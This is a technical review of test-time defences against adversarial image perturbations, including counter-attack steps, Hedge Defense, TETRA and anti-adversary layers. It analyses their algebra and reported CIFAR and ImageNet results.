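A signed step toward $j$ still closes the gap between $j$ and $a$, but it can affect a third label differently than the unsigned step does. For example, if an image has three colour values, $g_j - g_a$ is (1, 0.1, 0.1) and $g_y$ is (0.1, −0.5, −0.5), the unsigned step changes logit $y$ by 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. The sign operation turns the step into (1, 1, 1), which changes logit $y$ by −0.9. The second and third colour values now change as much as the first, although each has only a tenth of its effect on the gap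 between $j$ and $a$.

Taking the sign of each gradient also gives the predicted label too much weight. A step toward the predicted label $a$ has the direction $(1 - p_a)(g_a - m)$, where $m$ is the probability-weighted average gradient of the other labels. When $p_a = 0.99$, the factor $1 - p_a$ is 0.01, so this step would barely affect a sum of raw gradients. Taking signs removes that factor. If the random draw includes the predicted label, as it usually does on CIFAR-10, its step is as large as any other and points in the wrong direction.

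Curvature is harder to analyze theoretically. Roth and colleagues found that as they moved an image along the attacker's direction, the features changed at a nearly constant rate toward the wrong label over the relevant range. A step back along that direction should therefore have predictable effects. But the defender doesn't know the attacker's direction, and the slopes may change faster in the directions of the defensive steps.

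Recomputing the gradient would normally help with curvature, but Zhang and Xu got worse results with several steps than with one. Judging from the algebra, this may be because once the first step has made $y$ the top prediction, the average $\sum_k p_k g_k$ gives the most weight to $g_y$ instead of $g_a$, so the next steps lower the correct label again.

### The ship and the frog

Zhang and Xu illustrate their idea with two CIFAR-10 images, a ship and a frog, after a ten-step untargeted attack. They take one step toward a single label at a time and print all ten probabilities after each step. These are the results in per cent:

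| Image | Step toward | Attacker's label | Correct label | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | No step | 99 (automobile) | 0.0014 | Automobile |
| Ship | Bird | 14.9 | 3.7 | Bird, 65.5 |
| Ship | Cat | 24.0 | 9.6 | Cat, 29.9 |
| Ship | Deer | 25.3 | 29.7 | Ship |
| Ship | Dog | 11.5 | 23.3 | Bird, 23.4 |
| Frog | No step | 99 (cat) | 0.0005 | Cat |
| Frog | Airplane | 31.8 | 9.4 | Cat |
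| Frog | Automobile | 3.9 | 48.8 | Frog |
| Frog | Bird | 2.7 | 7.2 | Bird, 78.3 |
| Frog | Dog | 3.5 | 50.0 | Frog |

Before any step, "ship" is the least likely of the ten labels for the picture of a ship, and "frog" is the second least likely for the picture of a frog. This would be expected from an untargeted attack that kept lowering the probability of the correct label.

All eight steps lower the probability of the attacker's label and raise that of the correct one, as Zhang and Xu say. But the correct label ranks first after only one of the four steps for the ship and two of the four for the frog. In three of the five failures, the label the defender aimed at ranks first instead. In the fourth, the step toward "dog" makes the model classify the ship as a bird, by a tenth of a percentage point. In the fifth, the model still classifies the frog as a cat after the step toward "airplane".

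(One column contains an error. The frog's probabilities after the step toward "bird" add up to 1.32, and its entries for "ship" and "truck" are identical to those in the ship's column for "deer", so somebody probably copied them. The other eight add up to 0.991, so "bird" ranks first in any case.)

A rise in the correct label's probability is weak evidence by itself. When the attacker's label drops from 99% to 25%, the other nine labels together gain what it loses, and in these examples all nine rise after every step. The ratio of each label's probability after the step to its probability before it is more informative, though Zhang and Xu do not calculate it. In seven of the eight steps, the correct label's probability grew by a larger factor than any other label's, including that of the label the defender aimed at. For the ship's step toward "deer", the factor is about 21,000 for "ship"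 and at most about 1,600 for any other label. The exception is the ship's step toward "bird", where "bird" grows about 7,400-fold and "ship" about 2,600-fold.

Since the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, the label with the largest factor is the one whose logit rose the most. Both images therefore resemble the favourable row of the four-label example, where the correct label rises as the attacker's label falls. The correct label often still does not become the top prediction, because its probability started much lower or because the step gave an extra increase to the label it targeted. Two images chosen to illustrate the method in the paper that proposed it cannot show how common this pattern is, and the figure does not include the sum of nine steps that the method uses.

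Roth and colleagues saw much the same with random noise. As they added noise to attacked images, the probability of the correct label rose faster than that of its strongest competitor up to intermediate noise levels, but it never became the highest. They concluded that noise alone does not generally restore the correct label, so they looked for the label whose score rose by an unusual amount. With a second classifier trained on such rises, they raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 2.6% to 92.7% against an attacker who did not know about the defense. The correct label's logit can thus rise by a clearly unusual amount without becoming the highest, but Zhang and Xu's method does not use the size of that rise, because it returns the top label after the step.

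### The same step on a clean input

On a clean input the predicted label is usually correct, and every step toward another label then contains $-g_y$. The four-label example covers this case if the label names are swapped, and it shows a correct label with a logit of 6 losing its lead to an opposed label with a logit of −1 just before $s = 3$. The defence can do more good than harm only if clean inputs differ from attacked ones in their margins or in the arrangement of their gradients.

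Zhang and Xu measured accuracy on clean images for both versions of their method, with steps toward the drawn labels and with steps away from them:

| Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.8 | 89.7 | 74.2 | 64.7 |
| Cropping and rescaling | 83.3 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 61.5 |
| Steps toward drawn labels | 61.2 | 75.3 | 8.3 | 47.4 |
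| Steps away from drawn labels | 87.1 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 65.1 |

Steps toward the drawn labels greatly reduce accuracy. The mixup model for CIFAR-100 goes from classifying three in four clean images correctly to one in twelve. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from which labels are drawn. On CIFAR-10, the nine labels usually include the predicted one, and the step toward it reinforces the current prediction. On CIFAR-100 they rarely do, so there is usually no step that reinforces the correct label.

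That model's 8.3% accuracy on clean images also shows that its robust accuracies overstate its robustness. With the same steps and no other defence, it classified 14.3% of images correctly after the 200-step untargeted attack and 33.8% after the targeted one. But a perturbation of zero fits any budget, so an attacker can leave every image unchanged, and the model's accuracy against the best attack within the budget can be no higher than 8.3%. The CIFAR-10 mixup model has the same problem on a smaller scale, scoring 63.1% under the 200-step targeted attack and 61.2% with no attack.

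Steps away from the drawn labels look far better in the table because they reinforce the current prediction, whatever it is. When the model is confident of $a$, their direction is about $g_a - g_j$. This helps on a clean input but hurts on an attacked one. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) steps away from all the labels at once, and accuracy under PGD stayed at 0.00% on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model.

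Zhang and Xu write that their method mostly does very well on clean images when it steps away from the labels. For the mixup models, however, they report robust accuracy only for steps toward the labels, so the 87.1% on clean images and the 31.7% on attacked ones come from two different defences. They report robust accuracy for steps away only for the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model under targeted attacks, where these steps raised it from 49.8% to 53.2% at 200 steps. Gradients of equal length, as in the four-label example, would not explain even that small gain.

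### Cancelling the perturbation or displacing the label

Zhang and Xu speak of counteracting the adversarial perturbation, which suggests that the defensive perturbation $\eta$ removes at least part of the attacker's $\delta$ and brings the image back toward the clean one. A defence can also succeed by moving the image out of the region where the model predicts the wrong label, while leaving $\delta$ almost entirely in place. Both can restore the correct label, so measuring accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

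In this field, "reversing" an attack can mean recovering the correct label or recovering the perturbation. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, define reversibility as the accuracy with which one can retrieve the original or true label, regardless of whether the perturbation is recovered. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, compute a "reverse attack" that restores structure which attacks tend to disturb, and judge it mainly by whether the model predicts the correct label again. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, try to recover the perturbation itself. They warn that a denoiser can reproduce the pixels well and still miss the part of the perturbation that changed the label.

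The cosine between $\delta$ and $-\eta$ measures how well the defender's step cancels the attack. It is 1 if the defender moves straight back, 0 if the defender moves at right angles to the attack, and typically within about 0.02 of 0 for two random directions in a CIFAR image. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, measured this cosine for a related defence. They assume that a detector has already flagged the input as attacked, so they have no clean inputs to protect, and they step away from the predicted label until the label changes.

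The direction of such a step is $(1 - p_a)(m - g_a)$. It contains $-g_a$, like Zhang and Xu's steps, but $m$ weights the other labels by their probabilities, so the runner-up gets the most weight. Morimoto and colleagues argue that if only two labels matter and the model is linear, this direction is the exact reverse of the attack.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for five attacks. BIM is PGD without the random start, and DeepFool and CW (Carlini–Wagner) search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. LocalSearch alters a few pixels at a time and uses no gradients. The last two columns are for a single signed step.

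| Attack | Cosine, signed step | Cosine, unsigned steps | Length of the step relative to the attack | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| BIM | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.2% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3.5% | 100% |
| CW | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.8% | 100% |
| LocalSearch | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.6% | 91.1% |

The cosines for the four gradient-based attacks are far above chance, so the defender's gradient at the attacked image contains information about where the attack came from. Against CW, which does not use signs, unsigned steps point almost exactly opposite to the attack, and taking the sign loses much of that agreement. The signed step is the better match for BIM, which does use signs.

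But these steps cancel very little of the attacker's perturbation. Even against DeepFool, where the signed step has its best combination of length and cosine, it shortens the perturbation by less than 2%. The correct label returns because the attacks in this test mostly stop just past the boundary, where a small step is enough to cross back. The clearest example is LocalSearch, where the step is at right angles to the attack and still restores the label nine times out of ten.

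A high cosine between the defensive step and the reversed attack does not guarantee the right label either. Suppose a targeted attack moved the image in the four-label example along $g_a - g_y$. With unrelated gradients, the cosine is 0.82, but $y$ never becomes the top label. In the favourable case, the cosine is 0.93. The small part of the step that does not reverse the attack raises the bystander labels enough to decide the outcome.

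Morimoto and colleagues also found that the step could lead to a bystander label, neither the attacker's nor the correct one, when the attacker chose a less likely target. Against single-step targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, their signed step restored 95.7% of labels when the target was the model's second choice, 27.0% when it was the third and 12.2% when it was the fifth. Attacks targeting lower-ranked labels also needed much larger perturbations. In one failure they plotted, the image moved from the attacker's label to a bystander that lay between that label and the correct one.

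If an attack stops close to the boundary, the defender may not need a gradient. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tuned PGD and CW attacks to stay as close as possible to the original image, with an attacker unaware of the defence. It reports that every kind of input perturbation it tried recovered a substantial share of the labels, bringing accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Zhang and Xu's attacks use more of the 8/255 budget. Against such attacks, noise on the CIFAR-10 mixup model brought accuracy to at most 13.5% when the attack was untargeted and 37.7% when it was targeted. Recovering the correct label is therefore harder in Zhang and Xu's setting than in Morimoto and colleagues', and the cosines above may not hold there.

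Larger changes to an image can also restore labels without cancelling the perturbation. Some defenders run the input through a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise to a picture and then removes it, on the theory that this also removes the perturbation. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that this treatment increased the average distance between CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, even though it makes classifiers more robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that the treatment rarely restores the original image and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation.

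In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) start from this lack of alignment in CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text. The attacker raises the loss for the correct label, whereas the defence they build on pushes the image away from its current representation inside the model. They see these aims as fundamentally mismatched, so they add random sideways movement to the defensive steps. The cosines they report compare defensive perturbations with one another, so they measure how much those perturbations vary, not how well they cancel the attack.

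Adding $\eta$ brings the image closer to the clean one only if $\eta$ is shorter than twice the cosine times the length of $\delta$. Zhang and Xu's defensive perturbation moves nearly every colour value by 4/255 or 8/255, so its total length is between 0.87 and 1.74 on a CIFAR image. If their attacks are about as long as the 1.08 that Liu and Wei measured for PGD with the same budget, the cosine has to exceed a threshold between 0.40 and 0.81. Below that threshold, the defence leaves the image further from the original than the attack did, even when it restores the label. Zhang and Xu had both perturbations for every test image and could have computed the cosine, but they report only accuracies.

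## Attacking every class at once: the case from unequal gradients

In June 2021, three months after Zhang and Xu first posted their method, Wu and colleagues proposed a defence that also uses gradients for many labels but moves the image the opposite way. Their Hedge Defense raises the loss for every label, including the correct one. They argue, without relying on overfitting, that adversarial training makes the correct label harder to dislodge than a false one, so raising the loss for all labels together will dislodge the false one first.

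### The algorithm and the reason for it

The defence first adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to each colour value. It then takes 20 signed steps of $\eta = 4/255$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, x^{t}, k)\right)\right)$$

$K$ is the number of labels, and $\Pi$ keeps each colour value within 8/255 of its value in the incoming image. The network then classifies the result. The procedure is the PGD attack that Wu and colleagues test against, with the same settings, but it uses the sum over all labels instead of the loss for the correct label.

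Unlike Zhang and Xu, Wu and colleagues add the labels' gradients before taking the sign, so a label with a steep loss has more influence, as their argument requires.

Adversarial training lowers the correct label's loss on attacked images, so that loss should change slowly around each training image. The training doesn't flatten the losses for false labels in this way. If an attack makes the model predict a false label, the loss for that label should be steep while the loss for the correct label is still fairly flat. A gradient step that increases the sum of all the labels' losses therefore raises the false label's loss most. As the false label loses probability, the correct label can gain some. On a clean image, the correct label's loss is again the flat one, so the model should still predict that label after the same step.

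A short derivation, which is not in the paper, puts this argument in its strongest form. Let $a$ be the false label that the network predicts and $y$ the correct one, and suppose that only their two losses matter. A small step along $\nabla L_a + \nabla L_y$ changes the gap $L_a - L_y$ at the rate

$$(\nabla L_a - \nabla L_y)\cdot(\nabla L_a + \nabla L_y) = \|\nabla L_a\|^2 - \|\nabla L_y\|^2$$

When the defender attacks both the correct label and the false one, the label with the steeper loss has the larger rise in loss. The correct label therefore gains on the false one whenever the correct label's loss is flatter.

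### Is the false label really easier to dislodge?

Wu and colleagues checked this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. They estimated how fast the losses for the false and the correct label change near each image. The loss for the false label was generally steeper on images where the defence had corrected the prediction, and the loss for the correct label was generally steeper where the defence had made a correct prediction wrong. If the estimates come from the same movements that changed the labels, part of this pattern is automatic, because a prediction changes only when the loss for the old label rises relative to the loss for the new one.

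Corrected images outnumbered spoiled ones. Under PGD, accuracy on this network rose from 55.83% to 58.99%, a net gain of about 316 of the 10,000 test images. As the attacker's budget grew, the number of corrected images rose while the number of spoiled ones hardly changed.

In a second check, they attacked the 8,492 test images that the network classified correctly, then attacked whatever label the network predicted afterwards. The first attack succeeded on 2,908 images. The second attack changed the label of 2,889 of these, or 99%, and returned 1,928 to the correct label. It changed the label of only 2,551, or 46%, of the 5,584 images on which the first attack had failed.

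This supports the claim less strongly than it seems to, because the two groups did not start on equal terms. Each of the 2,908 images is within 8/255 of its clean version, which the network classifies correctly. If the second attack had the same budget as the first, it could always change the false label by going back to that version. The other 5,584 images may have no different label within reach. The 99% is therefore weak evidence about slopes. The 66% that returned to the correct label rather than another false one is more informative. Stepping away from the predicted label would still have been a poor defence for this network, since it spoiled 623 more images than it corrected.

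### Results

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for three networks: the strongest that Wu and colleagues tested, the TRADES network and an ordinarily trained one. "Noise" means a random change of up to 8/255 per colour value, without gradient steps. CW here raises the highest logit of any wrong class above that of the correct class, within the usual budget. Square uses the network's outputs but no gradients. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all nine attacks in the study.

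| Network | Defence | Clean | PGD | CW | Square | AutoAttack | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | None | 91.10 | 69.16 | 67.48 | 71.76 | 66.16 | 66.15 |
| Strongest | Noise | 90.82 | 69.34 | 71.35 | 77.58 | 67.76 | 66.24 |
| Strongest | Hedge Defense | 90.62 | 71.43 | 78.42 | 83.30 | 72.66 | 68.61 |
| TRADES | None | 84.92 | 55.83 | 54.47 | 59.45 | 53.09 | 53.06 |
| TRADES | Noise | 84.69 | 56.03 | 58.65 | 67.79 | 54.51 | 53.02 |
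| TRADES | Hedge Defense | 83.99 | 58.99 | 69.98 | 74.71 | 61.28 | 56.21 |
| Ordinary | None | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | Noise | 91.32 | 0.00 | 15.97 | 56.41 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | Hedge Defense | 91.50 | 0.00 | 15.66 | 56.37 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

The headline figure is the rise from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack. Noise alone supplies 1.6 of those 6.5 points. Against PGD the gain is 2.3 points, of which noise supplies 0.2. The last column is the fairest summary, since an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. There the defence adds 2.5 points on the strongest network. Across all 25 adversarially trained networks it adds between 0.9 and 5.4. (Two of the 25 have identical figures in every column, so one set is probably a copy.)

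CW is slightly stronger than PGD against the undefended TRADES network but much weaker once the defence is added. Wu and colleagues conclude that CW is strong because it raises one false logit directly, which also makes its effect easier to undo.

The defence changes accuracy on clean images only slightly, from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8 across the 25 networks. Zhang and Xu's steps toward the drawn labels reduce clean accuracy far more.

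The gains also appear on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 37.29% to 45.00%. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used networks trained with a fast form of adversarial training and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD, restarting up to ten times per image. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy rises from 33.18% to 38.54% on a 101-layer network and by more than four percentage points on a 50-layer one.

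The ordinary network gains no more from Hedge Defense than from noise. Researchers who later defended CLIP treat this dependence on adversarial training as the method's main limitation. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, call Hedge Defense the method most similar to their own, but name its need for an adversarially trained network as an important difference. Jiang and colleagues raise the same objection.

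All the figures in the table come from attacks computed on the static model. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found no clear improvement once the attacker took the defence into account.

### The one-dimensional model

To explain the mechanism, Wu and colleagues use a classifier that takes a single number $x$. The correct label is +1 if $x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The classifier scores both labels and predicts the one with the higher score. The correct label's score has a gentle slope of size $k_t$, while the false label's score has a steeper slope of size $k_f$. For positive $x$, the score of +1 is $k_t x$ and the score of −1 is $-k_f x$. For negative $x$, the sizes of the two slopes swap.

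The trained classifier has the right slopes, but its score for +1 is too low by a constant, which moves its decision boundary from 0 to $\zeta$. Every clean input is farther than the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ from 0, so a classifier without this bias would resist every attack.

With $k_t = 0.1$, $k_f = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, the constant is 0.55. A clean input at 1.2 has a score of −0.43 for +1 and −1.2 for −1, so the classifier correctly predicts +1. The attacker moves the input to 0.2, where the scores are −0.53 and −0.2 and the prediction is −1. The defender then moves the input to lower the sum of the two scores. The slopes at 0.2 are 0.1 and −1, which add up to −0.9, so the sum falls as $x$ increases. The defender moves right by the full budget, back to 1.2, and the classifier predicts +1 again.

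The example works because the slopes already reveal the correct label. Their sum changes sign at 0, the true boundary, while the scores tie at 0.5. A defender who trusted the model could read the label off that sign without moving the input. The example therefore relies on the strong assumption that training has put the correct boundary into the slopes and a wrong one into the scores.

### The direction the algorithm takes

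In this example the defender lowers the sum of the raw scores. The algorithm does something else, since it raises the sum of the cross-entropy losses, and these pass through softmax. Writing $g_k$ for the input gradient of logit $k$, as before, and differentiating the sum gives

$$\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (K p_k - 1)\, g_k$$

The factor $K p_k - 1$ is positive for labels with probability above $1/K$ and negative for labels below it. If there are ten labels and the attacker has raised the false label to 99%, the false label's gradient has a factor of 8.9, while each of the others, including the correct label's, has a factor of about −0.99. The step pushes toward the false label and away from the rest. A step that lowered the raw scores would instead give all ten labels a factor of −1.

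Summing the directions of steps toward each of the $K$ labels gives the same expression with the opposite sign. Hedge Defense moves the image in the opposite direction to Zhang and Xu's method, apart from the random draw and when each method takes signs.

Wu and colleagues tried the reversed direction as an attack that does not need the correct label. Over 20 steps, it cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06% and the TRADES network's from 84.92% to 79.97%. This attack is in effect a many-step version of Zhang and Xu's defence with every label drawn. Its results help explain why their defence lowers clean accuracy so much and why more steps made it worse.

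The paper also describes the objective in a way that fits the algebra better than the one-dimensional model does. Wu and colleagues show that raising the summed loss is equivalent to maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the network's output and a uniform distribution. The defence therefore moves the input toward a more lopsided prediction. They reason that attacked inputs usually get low-confidence predictions and clean inputs sharper ones, so moving away from uncertainty may lead back toward the clean image. But this does not establish which label the sharper prediction will favour.

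With only two labels it is always the current one, at least for small steps. The two factors become $2p_1 - 1$ and $-(2p_1 - 1)$, so the direction is

$$(2p_1 - 1)(g_1 - g_2)$$

which widens the lead of whichever label is ahead. The condition about flat losses fails for the same reason. The gradients of the two losses have lengths $p_2\|g_1 - g_2\|$ and $p_1\|g_1 - g_2\|$, so the label that is behind always has the steeper loss. On a misclassified input, that is the correct label.

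In the one-dimensional example, the algorithm's objective produces the opposite of the paper's result. At 0.2, softmax gives the false label a probability of 58%. Raising the summed loss moves the input left to −0.8, where that probability is 81%. An exhaustive search between −0.8 and 1.2 would also choose −0.8, because the network gives the correct label a probability of only 68% at 1.2.

The probabilities also do not depend on the individual values of the raw slopes $k_t$ and $k_f$. Adding $0.9x$ to both scores leaves every probability unchanged but changes the slopes at 0.2 to 1 and −0.1. The correct label then has the steeper score, and a step that lowers the sum of the scores goes left instead of right.

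In an appendix, Wu and colleagues extend the one-dimensional model to clean inputs, larger biases and attacks with several steps, but they use raw scores throughout and do not address the difference from softmax. They acknowledge that the defensive step can move an input in the same direction as the attack when the clean input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true boundary. For instance, an input at −0.5 that an attacker has moved to 0.5 ends up at 1.5. They point out that no classifier could avoid this error, because a clean input with the other label might also lie at 0.5.

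### How a label can still flip

The algebra covers small steps from the attacked image, whereas the defence starts with noise and takes large steps. Both differences make it possible for the model to predict the correct label.

In the one-dimensional example, uniform noise of up to 1 moves the attacked input from 0.2 to a point between −0.8 and 1.2. It has a 35% chance of landing beyond the boundary at 0.5, where the label is correct, and the gradient steps then carry it to 1.2. If it lands short of the boundary, they carry it to −0.8. The steps strengthen whichever label the input has after the noise, so the defence restores the correct label exactly as often as noise alone would.

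The ordinary network behaves in almost the same way, although it has ten labels. Across all nine attacks, its accuracy with Hedge Defense stays within 0.31 points of its accuracy with noise. Such a network tends to give nearly all the probability to one label, so it is close to the case where the steps reinforce the current prediction.

On adversarially trained networks the defence clearly beats noise, so something else must contribute. These networks spread their probability more widely, so several labels can have probabilities above $1/K$. Suppose the false label has 40%, the correct label 35% and each of eight others about 3%. The factors are 3.0 for the false label, 2.5 for the correct one and −0.7 for each of the rest. The step pushes toward both leading labels, and which one gains more depends on the gradients.

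If the ten gradients are orthogonal, the false label's logit rises at a rate of $3.0\,\|g_a\|^2$ and the correct label's at $2.5\,\|g_y\|^2$, so the correct label catches up only if its logit is about 10% steeper. Flatness therefore doesn't necessarily favour the correct label. The argument from two losses leads to the opposite conclusion because it leaves out the other eight losses in the sum. Raising those eight pushes up both leading logits, and it pushes the steeper one up more.

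Real gradients are not orthogonal, so the eight unlikely labels could instead shift the result toward the true label. If a network mistakes a ship for a cat, a step away from "dog", "deer" and "horse" may also lower the score for "cat", since the animals share many features, and affect "ship" less. Whether this happens often enough to explain the gains is an empirical question.

Step size also matters, because two steps of 4/255 are enough to go from the centre of the allowed range to its edge. The defender's budget equals the attacker's, so the clean image is within reach. If the network is more certain of the correct label at the clean image than of the false label anywhere nearby, a search for the most lopsided prediction can end on the correct label even though the slopes at the attacked image favoured the false one. Tracking the two logits over the 20 steps would help separate these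 explanations.

Two further results suggest that the reverse direction helps on adversarially trained networks, though the reason is unclear. Wu and colleagues got similar improvements from a variant that steps away from one randomly drawn label at a time. On the ordinary network, this variant reached only about 10% accuracy against PGD, the same as guessing among ten labels. Zhang and Xu also preferred steps away from the drawn labels only on an adversarially trained network.

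### Judging each label separately

A sum over all labels hides how easily the image can reach each one. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, keep the labels apart. Their defence, TETRA, starts from the incoming image once for every label $k$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$L_k(x + \delta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

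The first term moves the image toward label $k$, and the second penalises large changes, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. After 30 steps for each label, TETRA returns the label whose change has the smallest length.

Like Zhang and Xu's method, TETRA takes steps toward labels, but it uses the altered images only to measure distances, not to see which label the network now ranks first. A successful step toward "bird" therefore does not by itself make "bird" the answer, whereas it did for both the ship and the frog in Zhang and Xu's illustration.

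Blau and colleagues base the method on a property of adversarially trained networks called perceptually aligned gradients. Changing an image along such a network's gradient toward a class adds visible features of that class. In one of their pictures, moving a lorikeet toward "toucan" makes its wing look like part of a toucan. An attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so moving it toward "cat" should take little change, while moving it toward "horse" requires adding horse features. The gradients of an ordinary network lack this structure, and a small, meaningless change can move the image to almost any label.

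The formula gives another way to see why adversarial training matters, and it connects TETRA with the idea of unequal gradients. At the minimum, the two terms balance, so $\nabla L_k + \gamma\delta = 0$ and

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{\|\nabla L_k(x+\delta)\|_2}{\gamma}$$

The label with the smallest change is thus the one whose loss is flattest at the altered image. This is approximate in practice, because TETRA takes steps of fixed length and must stay within the valid colour range. If an attacker has made an ordinary network almost certain of a false label, the loss for that label is close to zero and nearly flat. Steps toward that label barely change the image, so TETRA returns the attacker's label.

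The results on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network match this. TETRA hardly changes the network's answers. Accuracy on clean images falls from 95.26% to 93.04% with TETRA, and accuracy under each of four attacks is only 1.1% to 1.2%.

On adversarially trained networks it does much better. Blau and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both tested what appear, from their clean accuracies, to be the same two networks, again with AutoAttack perturbations computed on the static model:

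| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Change in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hedge Defense | 90.62% | −0.5 | 72.66% | +6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TETRA | 88.18% | −2.9 | 72.02% | +6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hedge Defense | 68.67% | −0.5 | 45.00% | +7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TETRA | 59.83% | −9.3 | 44.66% | +7.8 |

The gains are almost the same, although one defence steps away from all the labels at once and the other steps toward each in turn. TETRA loses more clean accuracy, especially with 100 labels, perhaps because a wrong label is more likely to need the smallest change when there are more labels. When Blau and colleagues restricted the comparison on CIFAR-100 to the network's ten most likely labels, clean accuracy rose to 62.47% and robust accuracy to 46.09%.

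TETRA helps most against attacks that the network was not trained to resist. The same CIFAR-10 network was trained for a budget of 8/255, and at 16/255 TETRA raises its accuracy from 25.95% to 40.30%. When the perturbation's total length is limited to 1.0, instead of the change to each colour value being capped, TETRA raises accuracy from 27.21% to 49.21%.

Trying every label is slow. On CIFAR-10, TETRA takes 23 to 127 times as long as the network alone, and the full method is impractical on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. For ImageNet, Blau and colleagues considered only the 20 most likely labels. On one network, this raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 37.80% to 48.44% but lowered clean accuracy from 68.41% to 60.44%.

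The shortlist gives the attacker a new target, because TETRA can't return a label that isn't on it. Blau and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the correct label as far down the ranking as possible. On one ImageNet network, it removed the correct label from the top 20 for about 2.5% more of the images than PGD did. The attack targets only the shortlist, not the distance comparison TETRA uses to choose among the labels on it.

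## Defences that use only the predicted label, or no label

The defences described so far compute gradients for many labels. That becomes slow with 1,000 labels, and it requires a fixed list of labels, which some models do not have. Other defences use only the predicted label, which is always available, or no label at all.

A defender who knows only the predicted label can step toward it or away from it, and researchers have proposed both as defences.

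### Toward the predicted label

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, put an "anti-adversary layer" in front of the classifier. The layer finds the predicted label $\hat{y}$ of the incoming image and takes $K$ signed steps toward it, starting from $\gamma^0 = 0$:

$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k} - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\gamma^{k}, \hat{y})\right)$$

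The classifier then labels $x + \gamma^K$. The standard settings are two steps of $\alpha = 0.15$ on the scale from 0 to 1, without a clamp. A colour value can therefore change by as much as 0.30, or about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the usual attack budget.

This rule cannot be expected to correct an input that is already misclassified. If an attacker has made the classifier label a frog as "ship", the layer makes the classifier more certain of "ship". A label that already has more than half the probability remains the prediction when its probability rises. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and predicts +1 above 0 and −1 below it, and the layer moves every input 0.3 away from 0. A clean input at 0.5 goes to 0.8. If an attacker first moves that input to −0.1, the layer moves it to −0.4. The layer changes the classifier's confidence but leaves the decision boundary at 0, so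 the prediction stays wrong.

The layer is meant to disrupt a black-box attacker's search for a perturbation. The attacker tries small changes and watches the scores, while the layer keeps moving the input back toward high confidence. Alfarra and colleagues analyse SimBA, an attack that tries a random direction and keeps the change if it raises the loss. They prove that SimBA needs more queries when the layer undoes part of each change, about twice as many if it undoes half and the changes are small. If the layer undoes all of each change, the attack never succeeds. The proof assumes that the layer moves along the direction the attacker has just tried, which a real layer does only approximately.

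The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinarily trained networks after 10,000 queries by each of two attacks, Bandits and NES, which estimate gradients from queries. The noise defence adds a small random change to every query.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Noise | Anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bandits | 17.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 4.8 | 25.5 | 72.7 |
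| ImageNet, Bandits | 58.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet, NES | 21.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |

Noise works nearly as well as the layer against Bandits, but the layer is far better against NES on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy does not change on either dataset, as expected from a rule that reinforces existing predictions.

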